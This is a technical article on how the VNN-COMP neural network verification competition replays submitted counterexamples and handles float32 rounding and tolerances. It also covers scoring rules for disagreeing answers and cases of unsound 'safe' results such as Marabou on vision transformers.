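# How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples: replay, numerical tolerance and penalties for wrong answers

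## The competition, its two answers and its file formats

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that prove or refute properties of neural networks. Such a program, called a verifier or tool, takes a trained network and a property it should have, and tries to establish whether the property holds for every input in some region. The VNN-COMP website lists a 2019 workshop as the forerunner and dates the first competition to 2020. The networks come from tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, image classification and power grid control.

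A tool that reports a property as violated must submit an input that violates it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. The check depends on small numerical details, because two computers can get slightly different outputs from the same network and input.

### The question a verifier answers

Write $N(x)$ for the output of network $N$ on input $x$. The person posing the question fixes a set of allowed inputs, $\varphi$, and a set of acceptable outputs, $\psi$. In the formulation that Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, use, the tool then has to prove that

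$$\forall x:\quad x \in \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in \psi$$

or produce an input for which this fails. The competition's files carry the question the other way round, as a search for a bad input:

$$\exists x:\quad x \in \varphi \;\wedge\; N(x) \notin \psi.$$

The second formula is the exact negation of the first, and the two answers refer to the second. Their names come from SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. SAT ("satisfiable") means that some allowed input violates the property, and such an input is a counterexample. UNSAT means that there is none, so the property holds. Calling UNSAT the safe answer and SAT the unsafe answer makes it easier to remember that SAT means a violation.

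The most common property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image it labels correctly if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$.

### A small network to work with

A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs is enough to show most of what can happen:

$$h = \max(0,\; X_0 + X_1 - 1), \qquad Y_0 = 1 - h, \qquad Y_1 = h.$$

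The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, which nearly all of the competition's networks use somewhere. $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ can be read as scores for class 0 and class 1. The allowed inputs form a box, with $X_0$ and $X_1$ each between 0 and 1. The property is that the network scores class 0 higher for every allowed input, or $Y_0 > Y_1$. The violation condition is therefore $Y_0 \le Y_1$, so a tie counts as a violation.

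For this network, the violation condition holds exactly when $h \ge 0.5$, which means $X_0 + X_1 \ge 1.5$. The input (0.9, 0.8) lies in the box and gives $h = 0.7$, with outputs of 0.3 and 0.7, so it is a counterexample and the correct answer is unsafe.

If we shrink the box so that both inputs stop at 0.7, then $X_0 + X_1$ is at most 1.4 and $h$ is at most 0.4, so $Y_0$ is at least 0.6 and $Y_1$ is at most 0.4. The safe answer is correct, and these inequalities prove it for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. Many real tools use much the same method on larger networks. They compute bounds through the network layer by layer, and where the bounds are too loose to decide the answer, they split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

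### Instances, benchmarks and the missing answer key

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a property, a network and a time limit. The small network above, with its box, its condition and a limit of, say, 60 seconds, is one instance. For each instance, a tool answers safe or unsafe, returns "unknown", or runs out of time.

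A benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. ACAS Xu, a long-running benchmark, has 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and ten properties, which combine into 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each. safeNLP has 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, with a limit of 20 seconds each, while VGGNet16 has only 18, all on one image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. The rules cap the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, though two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this cap.

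For most of these instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. A counterexample settles the question, but a search can miss one that exists. In the small network, with both inputs running up to 1, one random point in eight is a counterexample. If the inputs stop at 0.76, it is about one in 2,900, and if they stop at 0.75, the only counterexample is the corner (0.75, 0.75), which random sampling would almost certainly miss. Real tools search more cleverly, usually by following the network's gradient towards a violation, but Brix and colleagues point out that these attacks are also incomplete, so a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

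The remaining option is proof, which can take a lot of computing time. One of the 2026 benchmarks grew out of an experiment with six image classifiers specially trained for robustness. α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about them and ran out of time on 2,994. In the competition itself, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, which consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. If the strongest tool can't solve an instance, the organisers generally can't either.

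Two benchmarks are exceptions, and their proposers built them to catch wrong answers. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, and encoded each as a small ReLU network with a violation condition. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer is known in advance for every instance. In SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, the correct answer is known in advance only for some of the 60 instances, where the team planted counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. A tool that calls one of these instances safe is wrong, even if every other tool agrees with it.

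Some ordinary benchmarks offer a weaker safeguard. In the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, about 18% of the instances have counterexamples, and the proposers kept these instances partly to expose incorrect "safe" answers. In the vision-transformer benchmark, however, the proposers removed the instances on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

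### The network file and the property file

For each instance, the tool receives two files and a time limit. The first file holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format that stores a network's operations and weights so that different programs can load them.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each network file computes. A working group has been writing one for part of the format since 2024, but no release date has been announced. In practice, $N(x)$ means whatever some program computes when it runs the file. For checking counterexamples, that program is onnxruntime, a software library for running ONNX networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers rely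 on the outputs onnxruntime computes and discard any that the tools supply.

The second file holds the property in VNN-LIB, a text format. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, set out its first version, which by then the competition had been using for two years. The small instance looks like this (X_0 in the file is $X_0$ in the formulas, and so on):

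```
; inputs and outputs of the network
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; the input box
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; the violation condition
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

A counterexample is an input that, together with the network's outputs Y_0 and Y_1 for it, satisfies all the assertions. The last line is the negation of the property $Y_0 > Y_1$, so a tool that proves the assertions unsatisfiable has proved the network safe. With ten classes instead of two, the last line would become an "or" over nine conditions, one for each class that could score at least as high as the correct one.

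Real files have the same structure but are longer. CAISAR, a program that translates properties into the input formats of various verifiers, generates declarations and bounds of this kind for the tool PyRAT.

The VNN-LIB file does not describe the network itself, which is in a separate ONNX file. Roy and colleagues defend this separation as deliberate because it lets tools verify the file that people deploy instead of a re-encoded copy. However, it also makes the meaning of the VNN-LIB file depend on the meaning of the ONNX file.

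The first version also had no official grammar. Every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different dialects. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a successor with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. In the new version the small network gets an explicit declaration:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

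(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

(The version line and the input box are left out here.) The word `float32` is new and sets the number format for the question. An author can write `real` instead, which explicitly allows tools to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the answer may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came in both the old and new versions of the format, and four in the smaller extended track came only in the new one.

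### From a friendly event to rented machines

The 2020 competition had eight teams and five benchmarks, and by design it named no winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware and reported the results. According to Brix and colleagues, the machines had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, which made the results impossible to compare.

The next year, the organisers ran the tools themselves. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes an event with twelve teams, which used ONNX and VNN-LIB as the standard formats. The organisers ran all the tools over two weeks on machines rented from Amazon Web Services, and many tools needed some back-and-forth with their developers to debug the installation. In 2022 the organisers automated the process, so that a team submitted its code through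 a web page and the system started a fresh machine, installed the tool and ran it. The competition also gained a standard file format for counterexamples that year.

The organisers run all the tools, but each team chooses its type of machine from a short list of similarly priced ones, some with a graphics processor (GPU) and some without. Of the thirteen tools in the 2026 ranking, ten ran on a GPU machine and three on a machine with only ordinary processors.

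### Rounding

Most networks store their numbers as float32, a 32-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the significand, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) gives 0.1 and 0.2 as examples of numbers that such a format cannot represent exactly. The computer stores the nearest number it can and rounds again after each addition or multiplication. This is usually harmless, but it can change the answer when two outputs are nearly tied. Take $X_0 = 0.75$ and $X_1 = 0.75 - 2^{-24}$ (about 0.74999994), both of which float32 can store exactly. Their true sum is slightly below 1.5, so $Y_0$ stays above $Y_1$ and the input is not a counterexample. Addition in 32 bits rounds the sum up to 1.5, which makes both outputs 0.5, and the tie counts as a violation. Addition in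 64 bits keeps the difference, so there is no violation. Among the twelve tools that Bak and colleagues list for 2021, four computed in 64 bits, one in 32, and five in either, depending on the network. Roy and colleagues note that many tools treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, which onnxruntime does not do when it recomputes the output. The result can also depend on the hardware. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs had been valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

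## Handing in and checking a counterexample

A tool that answers "sat" must also hand in a text file with its counterexample. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe the format, new that year, as similar to VNN-LIB. It takes the variable names and brackets from the property file and pairs each name with a number. For the small network with both inputs running from 0 to 1, the file could look like this:

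```
((X_0 0.9)
 (X_1 0.8)
 (Y_0 0.3)
 (Y_1 0.7))
```

The outer brackets enclose the whole list, and each inner pair holds one variable and its value, with the inputs first and then the outputs. The file contains no assertions, because the organisers already have the network and the property.

The tool must list every input, including those that the property holds fixed. In the 2022 Carvana UNet benchmark, the networks separate cars from their background in photographs. They take an array of 4 × 31 × 47 numbers, so a counterexample has 5,828 input lines, although about a quarter of them describe a fixed mask rather than the photograph. A counterexample file for that year's TinyImageNet classifier needs 12,288 lines for the pixels and 200 for the class scores.

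One counterexample is enough, since the question is only whether any exists. In 2022, VeraPak, a tool from Utah State University, usually found 20 to 50 before it stopped, and the extra ones didn't help it in the competition.

The output lines are redundant, because the organisers recompute the outputs from the inputs. Their check has six steps:

1. Read the file and collect the values.
2. Convert the decimals to the number format of the network.
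3. Test whether the input lies in the allowed region.
4. Run the network on the input in onnxruntime.
5. Evaluate the violation condition on the recomputed outputs.
6. Give a verdict.

A tool may take several minutes to find a counterexample, but replaying it requires only one pass through the network, which takes seconds even for VGGNet16.

### From decimals to the network's numbers

Reading the file is mostly routine, and a team can catch a missing bracket or a misspelt name before the competition. Brix and colleagues write that since 2022 teams have been able to test their tools as often as they like on the same types of machine that the organisers use for the final run.

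A subtler mistake is to number the inputs in a different order from the checker. The file is a flat list, and the checker has to arrange X_0, X_1 and the rest into the array that an image network takes, with dimensions for colour, height and width. If the tool lists the three colour values of each pixel together but the checker reads all the red values first, the network receives a scrambled picture. The replay will probably show no violation, even though the tool found a real one.

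The next step is the conversion to the network's number format, usually float32, which rounds both inputs in the example file:

$$0.9 \to 0.899999976\ldots \qquad 0.8 \to 0.800000012\ldots$$

A tool that works in 64 bits therefore uses a slightly different input from onnxruntime. For values between 0.5 and 1, the conversion shifts each input by at most $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which matters only for a counterexample already very close to the boundary.

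A tool can invalidate its own counterexample by printing too few digits. Suppose it finds the input (0.7512349, 0.7487653) for the small network. The two values add up to 1.5000002, just over the 1.5 that a violation requires. If the tool cuts both numbers off after six decimals, the file contains 0.751234 and 0.748765, which add up to only 1.499999 and no longer violate the property. A tool can avoid this problem by printing nine significant digits, which are enough to recover any float32 number exactly.

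### The input bounds

A counterexample counts only if its input is allowed. For a box, the checker compares each input with a lower and an upper bound:

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here too, the conversion can change the result. Suppose both inputs of the small network have an upper bound of 0.8 and the tool submits the corner (0.8, 0.8), which is a clear violation. As decimals, the submitted values equal the bounds, so the input is allowed. After conversion to float32, each value is about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ above 0.8, so a checker that converts the inputs but keeps the bounds in 64 bits will reject the file. If it also converts the bounds, the values equal them again and the input passes. An upper bound of 0.7 would not cause this problem, because 0.7 rounds down in float32.

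Counterexamples often lie on the edge of the box, because an attack that follows the gradient tends to push inputs as far as they may go and then clips them at the bound. If all 3,072 values of an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) are at a bound, and about half of the bounds round outwards, at least one value is practically certain to end up outside the box, which is enough to make the input disallowed. Whoever writes the property file can prevent this by choosing bounds that are float32 numbers and printing them with nine digits.

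Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the checker compared inputs with the original bounds and allowed no tolerance. The rules do not specify the number format for this comparison, and in the example above, the format determines whether the counterexample is valid.

Some properties have several boxes. The 2022 rules already allowed an "or" over several "and" groups on both the input and output sides. In the NN4Sys benchmark, some networks predict where a database stores a record, and the property requires every input from a given interval to produce an output in the matching output interval. The checker therefore has to compare each output with the interval paired with its input. An output that only misses a different pair's interval is not a counterexample, since a correct network's outputs do this all the time.

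### The replay

The checker now gives the converted input to onnxruntime and reads off the outputs. For the small network, with the additions done from left to right in float32, the steps are:

$$X_0 + X_1 \to 1.70000005, \qquad h \to 0.70000005,$$
$$Y_0 \to 0.29999995, \qquad Y_1 \to 0.70000005.$$

The file listed 0.3 and 0.7, so the reported and recomputed outputs differ by about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. $Y_1$ is still far larger than $Y_0$, so the violation is certain.

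For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specify that the replay uses ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and version 1.21.0 of the ONNX package, under Python 3.12. It runs on the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose for its tool. A counterexample found on a GPU must therefore still show a violation when replayed on a CPU. If two teams chose different machine types and submitted the same input, the organisers could replay it on different processors.

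Other programs may compute slightly different outputs from onnxruntime for the same network and input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, replayed counterexamples from the 2022 competition in C code and could not reproduce some of them. ONNX does not fix the order in which a program carries out the operations, so the C code and onnxruntime can both implement the file correctly and still produce results that differ in the last digits.

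### The violation condition and its margin

Once the checker has the recomputed outputs, it is more useful to calculate by how much they satisfy the violation condition or fall short of it than to give only a yes-or-no answer.

For a single condition of the form "left side ≤ right side", the slack is the right side minus the left side. The condition holds exactly when the slack is zero or positive. In the small network, the condition $Y_0 \le Y_1$ has slack $Y_1 - Y_0$, which is 0.4 for the replayed outputs above.

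Most properties combine several conditions as an "or" of "and" groups. Each group is one way to violate the property, and all the conditions in a group must hold together. Let $s_{kj}(y)$ be the slack of condition $j$ in group $k$ for the outputs $y$. A group is only as good as its worst condition, so we take the minimum within each group. One successful group is enough, so we then take the maximum over the groups. The result is the margin:

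$$m(y) = \max_k \; \min_j \; s_{kj}(y).$$

With a tolerance $t \ge 0$, the checker accepts the counterexample if

$$m(y) \ge -t.$$

This inequality holds exactly when every condition in at least one group is met to within $t$. When $t = 0$, it is the original violation condition.

For a classifier with correct class $c$, each group has one condition, $Y_c \le Y_j$, and the margin is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct one:

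$$m(y) = \max_{j \ne c} \,(Y_j - Y_c).$$

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Brix and colleagues discuss a property for an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It forbids outputs in which either strong turn scores lower than clear of conflict and both weak turns. This gives two groups of three conditions, one for each strong turn.

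Suppose that a replay gives 0.0200 for clear of conflict, 0.0150 for weak left, 0.0180 for weak right, 0.0170 for strong left and 0.0149 for strong right (these numbers are made up). The slacks are then:

| Group | Below clear of conflict | Below weak left | Below weak right | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.0030 | −0.0020 | 0.0010 | −0.0020 |
| Strong right | 0.0051 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0001 |

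The strong-left group fails because weak left scores lower than strong left. The strong-right group succeeds by 0.0001. The overall margin is the larger of the two groups' minima, so it is also 0.0001. If weak left had scored 0.0148 instead of 0.0150, the margin would have been −0.0001, and a checker without tolerance would have rejected the input.

The margin depends on the units. Multiplying all five scores by 1,000 multiplies the margin by 1,000 but doesn't change which advisory is lowest.

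### A shortfall of 0.0000003

Consider the input (0.75, 0.74999985) for the small network. In exact arithmetic, the inputs add up to 1.49999985, and so

$$Y_0 = 0.50000015, \qquad Y_1 = 0.49999985, \qquad m = -3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The checker rejects the input when $t = 0$, because it then requires $m \ge 0$, but accepts it when $t = 10^{-6}$, because it then requires only $m \ge -10^{-6}$.

Margins this small can occur in practice because some search methods stop once they reach the boundary. CGDTest, a tool from the University of Waterloo that came fifth in 2022, turns the violation condition into a loss function that is zero whenever the condition holds. It starts from a random input and follows the gradient until the loss reaches zero, which can leave hardly any margin.

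Tools that use an optimisation solver have a similar problem. Gurobi, a commercial solver that many of the participating tools use, by default accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to $10^{-6}$. It would therefore accept a point that falls short by $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and a tool that doesn't run the network on that point itself may submit it as a counterexample without detecting the shortfall.

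There is a case for some tolerance, but it can also make a checker accept a false counterexample. If the small network's input box ends exactly at the input above, so that $X_0$ is at most 0.75 and $X_1$ at most 0.74999985, then no allowed input has a margin above $-3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the property holds. A tool that proves this is right, but a checker with $t = 10^{-6}$ would accept a "counterexample" to the property.

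I doubt that a well-chosen value of $t$ can avoid such trouble. In float32, the sum of the two inputs changes in steps of $2^{-23}$ near 1.5, so the margin of the small network changes in steps of $2^{-22}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. A margin of exactly $-3 \times 10^{-7}$ therefore cannot occur, and the float32 replay gives $-4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ instead. With $t = 0$ and $t = 10^{-6}$ the verdicts are the same as before, but with $t = 4 \times 10^{-7}$ the exact calculation passes and the replay fails. A tolerance allows counterexamples whose margins rounding has pushed just below zero, but it creates new borderline cases near $-t$.

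### Three different tolerances

So far $t$ has applied only to the violation condition. A checker can also be lenient at two other points, and a participant can't tell from the word "tolerance" alone which of the three is meant.

The *input tolerance* widens the box. With an input tolerance of $t_{\text{in}}$, the checker accepts any input with

$$l_i - t_{\text{in}} \le x_i \le u_i + t_{\text{in}}.$$

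The *matching tolerance* is the difference that the checker allows between an output in the file and the same output on replay:

$$|y_i^{\text{file}} - y_i^{\text{replay}}| \le t_{\text{match}}.$$

The *violation tolerance* is the $t$ in $m(y) \ge -t$.

An input tolerance looks like the most harmless of these, because it would forgive the corner (0.8, 0.8) its $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$. But it lets the tool search a larger region, and the network can amplify the difference. In the small network near the boundary, the margin is

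$$m = 2(X_0 + X_1) - 3.$$

If both inputs may exceed their bounds by $10^{-6}$, the margin can grow by $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so this input tolerance has the same effect here as a violation tolerance of $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The effect can be much larger with more inputs. For example, if an image network had 12,288 inputs and its margin changed by only 0.01 for each unit of change in any one input, moving every input by $10^{-6}$ in the favourable direction would change the margin by about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

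The effect of an input tolerance also depends on the size of the box. In many image benchmarks each pixel may change by 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would extend this by 2.5%. Ladner and colleagues object to such tolerances because an instance with no counterexample under the original bounds may have one under the relaxed bounds. The objection applies to the violation tolerance too, as the box that ends at (0.75, 0.74999985) shows. But an input tolerance is harder to justify, because the tool can check the input it chooses against the bounds before handing it in, whereas it cannot control how onnxruntime rounds inside the network.

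The matching tolerance does not affect whether the property is violated. With $t_{\text{match}} = 0$, a checker would reject the file at the start of this section because 0.3 differs from 0.29999995, even though the counterexample violates the property by a margin of 0.4. A file can also match the replay exactly and contain no violation.

For both kinds of output tolerance, a single absolute number suits some networks better than others. The Carvana property requires the network to classify more than 1,314 pixels correctly. Near 1,314, float32 numbers are about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ apart, so a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is smaller than one rounding step and would work like a tolerance of zero. For the made-up aircraft scores, the same $10^{-4}$ is the whole difference between weak left and strong right. A relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the outputs, would help with the large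 numbers, but the rules would have to define what it is relative to, because the margin is a difference between outputs and can be tiny even when the outputs are huge.

### The values used from 2022 to 2024

Ladner and colleagues write that earlier editions accepted violations of the specification's constraints within a fixed tolerance, but they do not give its size. They contrast it with the stricter treatment of inputs in 2026, which suggests that the older tolerance covered the input bounds as well as the violation condition. The rules sections of the 2022 report by Müller and colleagues and the 2024 report by Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, do not include any tolerance.

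| Year | Input tolerance | Matching tolerance | Violation tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | apparently fixed; no published value found | no rule given | fixed; no published value found |
| 2023 | apparently fixed; no published value found | none needed, as the organisers discarded the reported outputs | fixed; no published value found |
| 2024 | apparently fixed; no published value found | none needed, as the organisers discarded the reported outputs | fixed; no published value found |

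Without these numbers, someone who read only the 2022 or 2024 rules could not tell whether a counterexample with a margin of $-3 \times 10^{-7}$ would pass. A cautious participant would submit only counterexamples with a positive margin in onnxruntime, preferably one large enough to stay positive despite some rounding. VNN-COMP (2022) published the results in a public repository and asked readers to help audit them, but an auditor who replays a borderline counterexample needs to know the tolerance to tell whether the verdict was correct.

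The written rules for these years also have no separate verdict for a counterexample that passes only because of the tolerance. They distinguish correct from incorrect results, and count an "unsafe" answer as correct exactly when the tool produces a valid counterexample. Whether a counterexample that relies on the tolerance counts as valid affects the other tools, because a valid counterexample proves every "safe" answer on that instance wrong. The organisers scored the 2025 competition twice, once with a small tolerance and once with none. The 2026 rules give counterexamples that rely on the tolerance a separate verdict, which does not count against tools that answered "safe".

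### The dispute over the reported outputs

The matching tolerance caused problems in 2023. Counterexample files were supposed to contain both the inputs and the outputs, but some tools left out the outputs for some instances, and in other files the outputs differed from those that onnxruntime computed. The rules were ambiguous about how to handle these files.

The organisers chose a lenient reading, in which only a counterexample's input matters. They discarded all the reported outputs, ran onnxruntime on the inputs and judged the counterexamples by the outputs it computed. On a strict reading, a file without correct outputs would not have been a proper counterexample, and the tool would have deserved the penalty for a wrong answer.

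In an appendix, they also published a ranking under the strict reading, which penalizes missing or incorrect outputs. In that ranking, PyRAT, the tool from the French research institute CEA-List, falls from third place to fifth. The two rankings use the same answers and inputs, and differ only in how they treat the submitted outputs, which the checker can recompute.

I find the organisers' choice easy to defend. The task is to determine whether some allowed input violates the property, and a wrong number after Y_0 doesn't change whether the input does. The strict reading would also have needed a tolerance for comparing outputs, because even a correct tool will rarely match onnxruntime to the last digit. The rules had not set one, so teams would have learned only after the competition how many digits had to agree.

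The reported outputs can still help reveal faults in a tool. A difference of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ is rounding, but a difference of 0.2 suggests that the tool has misread the network, perhaps by skipping a layer or putting the inputs in the wrong order. If its counterexample still passes the replay, that may be luck. The same misreading could affect the tool's safe answers, which the organisers can't check by replay. A large mismatch is therefore a good reason to examine the tool more closely, though a poor reason to reject the counterexample. Discarding the outputs ended the dispute but also removed this warning sign.

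Brix and colleagues repeat the rule in the 2024 report and again point to an alternative ranking in an appendix. Kaulen and colleagues repeat it for 2025 without the pointer, and the 2026 report has the same passage. All three reports still say that the rules were ambiguous, although by then everyone could know how the organisers would resolve the ambiguity. Today a tool loses nothing by leaving out its outputs, but it can lose the instance if it gets an input wrong by one digit too many.

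## Deciding which tool is wrong when answers disagree

In 2021, tools did not yet have to submit a counterexample when they reported that a property was violated, so the organisers had nothing to replay. If one tool answered safe and another unsafe, the organisers knew that one was wrong but could not tell which from the answers alone. Bak and colleagues call this an unexpected problem. They considered two solutions, both of which compare the tools' answers with each other.

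### Voting and odd one out

Under voting, the organisers take the majority's answer as correct and penalise every tool that gave the other one. Under the more cautious odd-one-out rule, they penalise a tool only if all the others gave the opposite answer. They leave the instance out of the scoring if several tools share the minority answer, or if only two tools finished and those two disagree.

Both methods can penalise the only tool that is right. In the small network with both inputs running from 0 to 0.75, the corner (0.75, 0.75) is the only counterexample. Suppose tool A computes that the inputs can add up to exactly 1.5 and answers unsafe. Tools B and C both wrongly parse the violation condition as $Y_0 < Y_1$, which excludes ties, and answer safe. B and C outvote A two to one, and A is also the odd one out.

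Voting and "odd one out" always agree when three tools give definite answers, because any disagreement is two against one. They can differ with five answers. If three tools answer safe and two answer unsafe, voting penalises the two, while "odd one out" drops the instance. Neither method protects a tool that is the only one to find a rare counterexample, although finding one is among the most useful things a tool can do.

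Taking a vote among the tools works best when they make mistakes independently, but in 2021 they shared a good deal of software. Debona began as a copy of VeriNet's code, and five of the twelve tools used the solver Gurobi. A fault in a shared component can produce several matching wrong answers, which are then counted as confirmation in a vote.

The choice of method changed most scores only slightly, but it could decide third place. With one way of subtracting the tools' startup times, OVAL from Oxford had 582.0 points and ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, had 581.1. With the other, ERAN led 643.4 to 581.8. The organisers gave both tools third place. Brix and colleagues later wrote that a majority vote had settled contradictions in 2021, but that year's report uses odd one out for its benchmark scores.

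That report also counts each tool's mismatches. Each one cost 100 points, so the benchmark scores reveal where they occurred:

| Tool | Team | Mismatches | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Hebrew University, Stanford and others | 26 | all in Verivital |
| Debona | RWTH Aachen | 14 | 12 in NN4Sys, 2 in ERAN's benchmark |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | 12 | 7 in Verivital, 5 in three others |
| NV.jl | Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern | 5 | all in ACAS Xu |
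| Venus | Imperial College London | 1 | NN4Sys |

Verivital consists of 60 questions about two classifiers of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, 53 safe and 7 unsafe. Marabou got credit for 27 safe and 7 unsafe answers, so its 26 mismatches were almost certainly unsafe answers to questions that the other tools answered safe. If Marabou had been required to submit its 26 counterexamples, replaying them would have shown in seconds whether they were real. NNV got credit for 53 safe answers and had 7 mismatches, which fits a tool that answered safe every time, including on the 7 unsafe questions.

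Bak and colleagues caution that a mismatching tool may have been right, so the table counts disagreements rather than proven errors. The table can also omit errors. On the OVAL team's benchmark, NNV gave 18 safe answers, and other tools contradicted two of them. The remaining 16 counted as correct, although the two leading tools had proved only 12 instances each.

### The burden of proof

The organisers dropped both methods in 2022. Under the rule that replaced them, as Müller and colleagues describe it, when tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation is correct if and only if it produces a valid counterexample. In the example above, tool A now submits (0.75, 0.75). The replay confirms the tie, so A is right and B and C get the penalty, however many other tools agree with them.

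The possible combinations are:

| Answers on one instance | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe only | none | Every safe answer counts as correct |
| Safe and unsafe | valid | The unsafe answer is correct, and every safe answer gets the penalty |
| Safe and unsafe | invalid or missing | The unsafe answer gets the penalty, and every safe answer counts as correct |
| Safe and two unsafe | one valid, one invalid | Only the tool with the valid counterexample is correct, and all the others get the penalty |
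| Unsafe only | valid | Every tool with a valid counterexample is correct |
| Unsafe only | invalid or missing | The written rule covers only disagreements |

A tool that answers "unknown" or runs out of time gets no points and no penalty in any of these cases. Since 2026, a counterexample that passes only within the tolerance no longer counts against safe answers.

In the fourth row, the second tool has not shown that the property is violated, and its claim could be a lucky guess. The outcome may still look unfair, because the claim is correct. Something similar happened to Agate, a new tool by David Shriver that came last in 2026. A late bug in the code that prepares Agate's counterexamples made some of them invalid, which contributed to its poor result, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

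The results tables in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) count missing counterexamples together with incorrect results. This suggests that a tool can be penalized for claiming a violation without a counterexample, even if no other tool contradicts it. The combined count also makes errors harder to diagnose. On a benchmark about the remaining lifetime of aircraft parts, five tools each found 27 violations, and NNV got 27 penalties. The table does not show whether NNV called these instances safe or submitted bad counterexamples.

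### Why false safe answers can go unnoticed

The rule treats wrong "unsafe" answers very differently from wrong "safe" answers. If a property holds, no allowed input violates it, so a tool that answers "unsafe" has no valid counterexample to submit. Except in borderline cases, replay exposes the error, even if no other tool can solve the instance.

A false "safe" answer comes with no counterexample to replay. The organisers could check it directly only if the tool supplied a machine-checkable proof, which the competition does not require. So they depend on another tool to find a valid counterexample within the time limit. If the counterexample is rare and all the tools use similar gradient attacks, they may all miss it, and the false answer then earns as many points as a real proof.

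In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues point out that if a benchmark contains no violated instances, a program that immediately answers safe every time gets full marks, and nobody can show that it is unsound. They suggest requiring a certain share of violated instances in every benchmark. This would catch such a program, but it might miss a subtler fault that affects only instances whose counterexamples are hard to find.

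Some participants openly give safe answers without a proof. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates the range of a network's outputs from the inputs it has tried, and answers safe if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Under the scoring without tolerance that Kaulen and colleagues publish, 1,122 of SobolBox's safe answers counted as correct in the 2025 regular track, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, which computes guaranteed bounds. Many of SobolBox's answers are probably true, but the scoring gives no extra credit for proving them.

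### Marabou and the vision transformers

The clearest known case dates from 2023. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of two small vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to each other. It had 200 robustness questions, 100 for each network, in which every pixel could change by up to 1/255. The team had removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple bounding method could prove robust, so the remaining images had no known counterexamples and were hard to prove robust.

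Only two tools scored on the benchmark:

| Tool | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| α,β-CROWN | 79 | 0 | 0 | 790 |

Marabou had apparently proved all 200 instances, including 121 that the eventual winner of the competition could not solve. No tool had a counterexample to any of them, so all 200 answers counted.

After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's answers were unreliable. Brix and colleagues explain the fault in a footnote to the 2023 report. Marabou computed bounds for the network, then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi as a set of constraints. A vision transformer multiplies computed values together, which makes these constraints harder than those of a plain ReLU network. Gurobi could report "Infeasible", meaning that no input satisfied the constraints, where counterexamples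 were to be expected, and Marabou then answered "safe".

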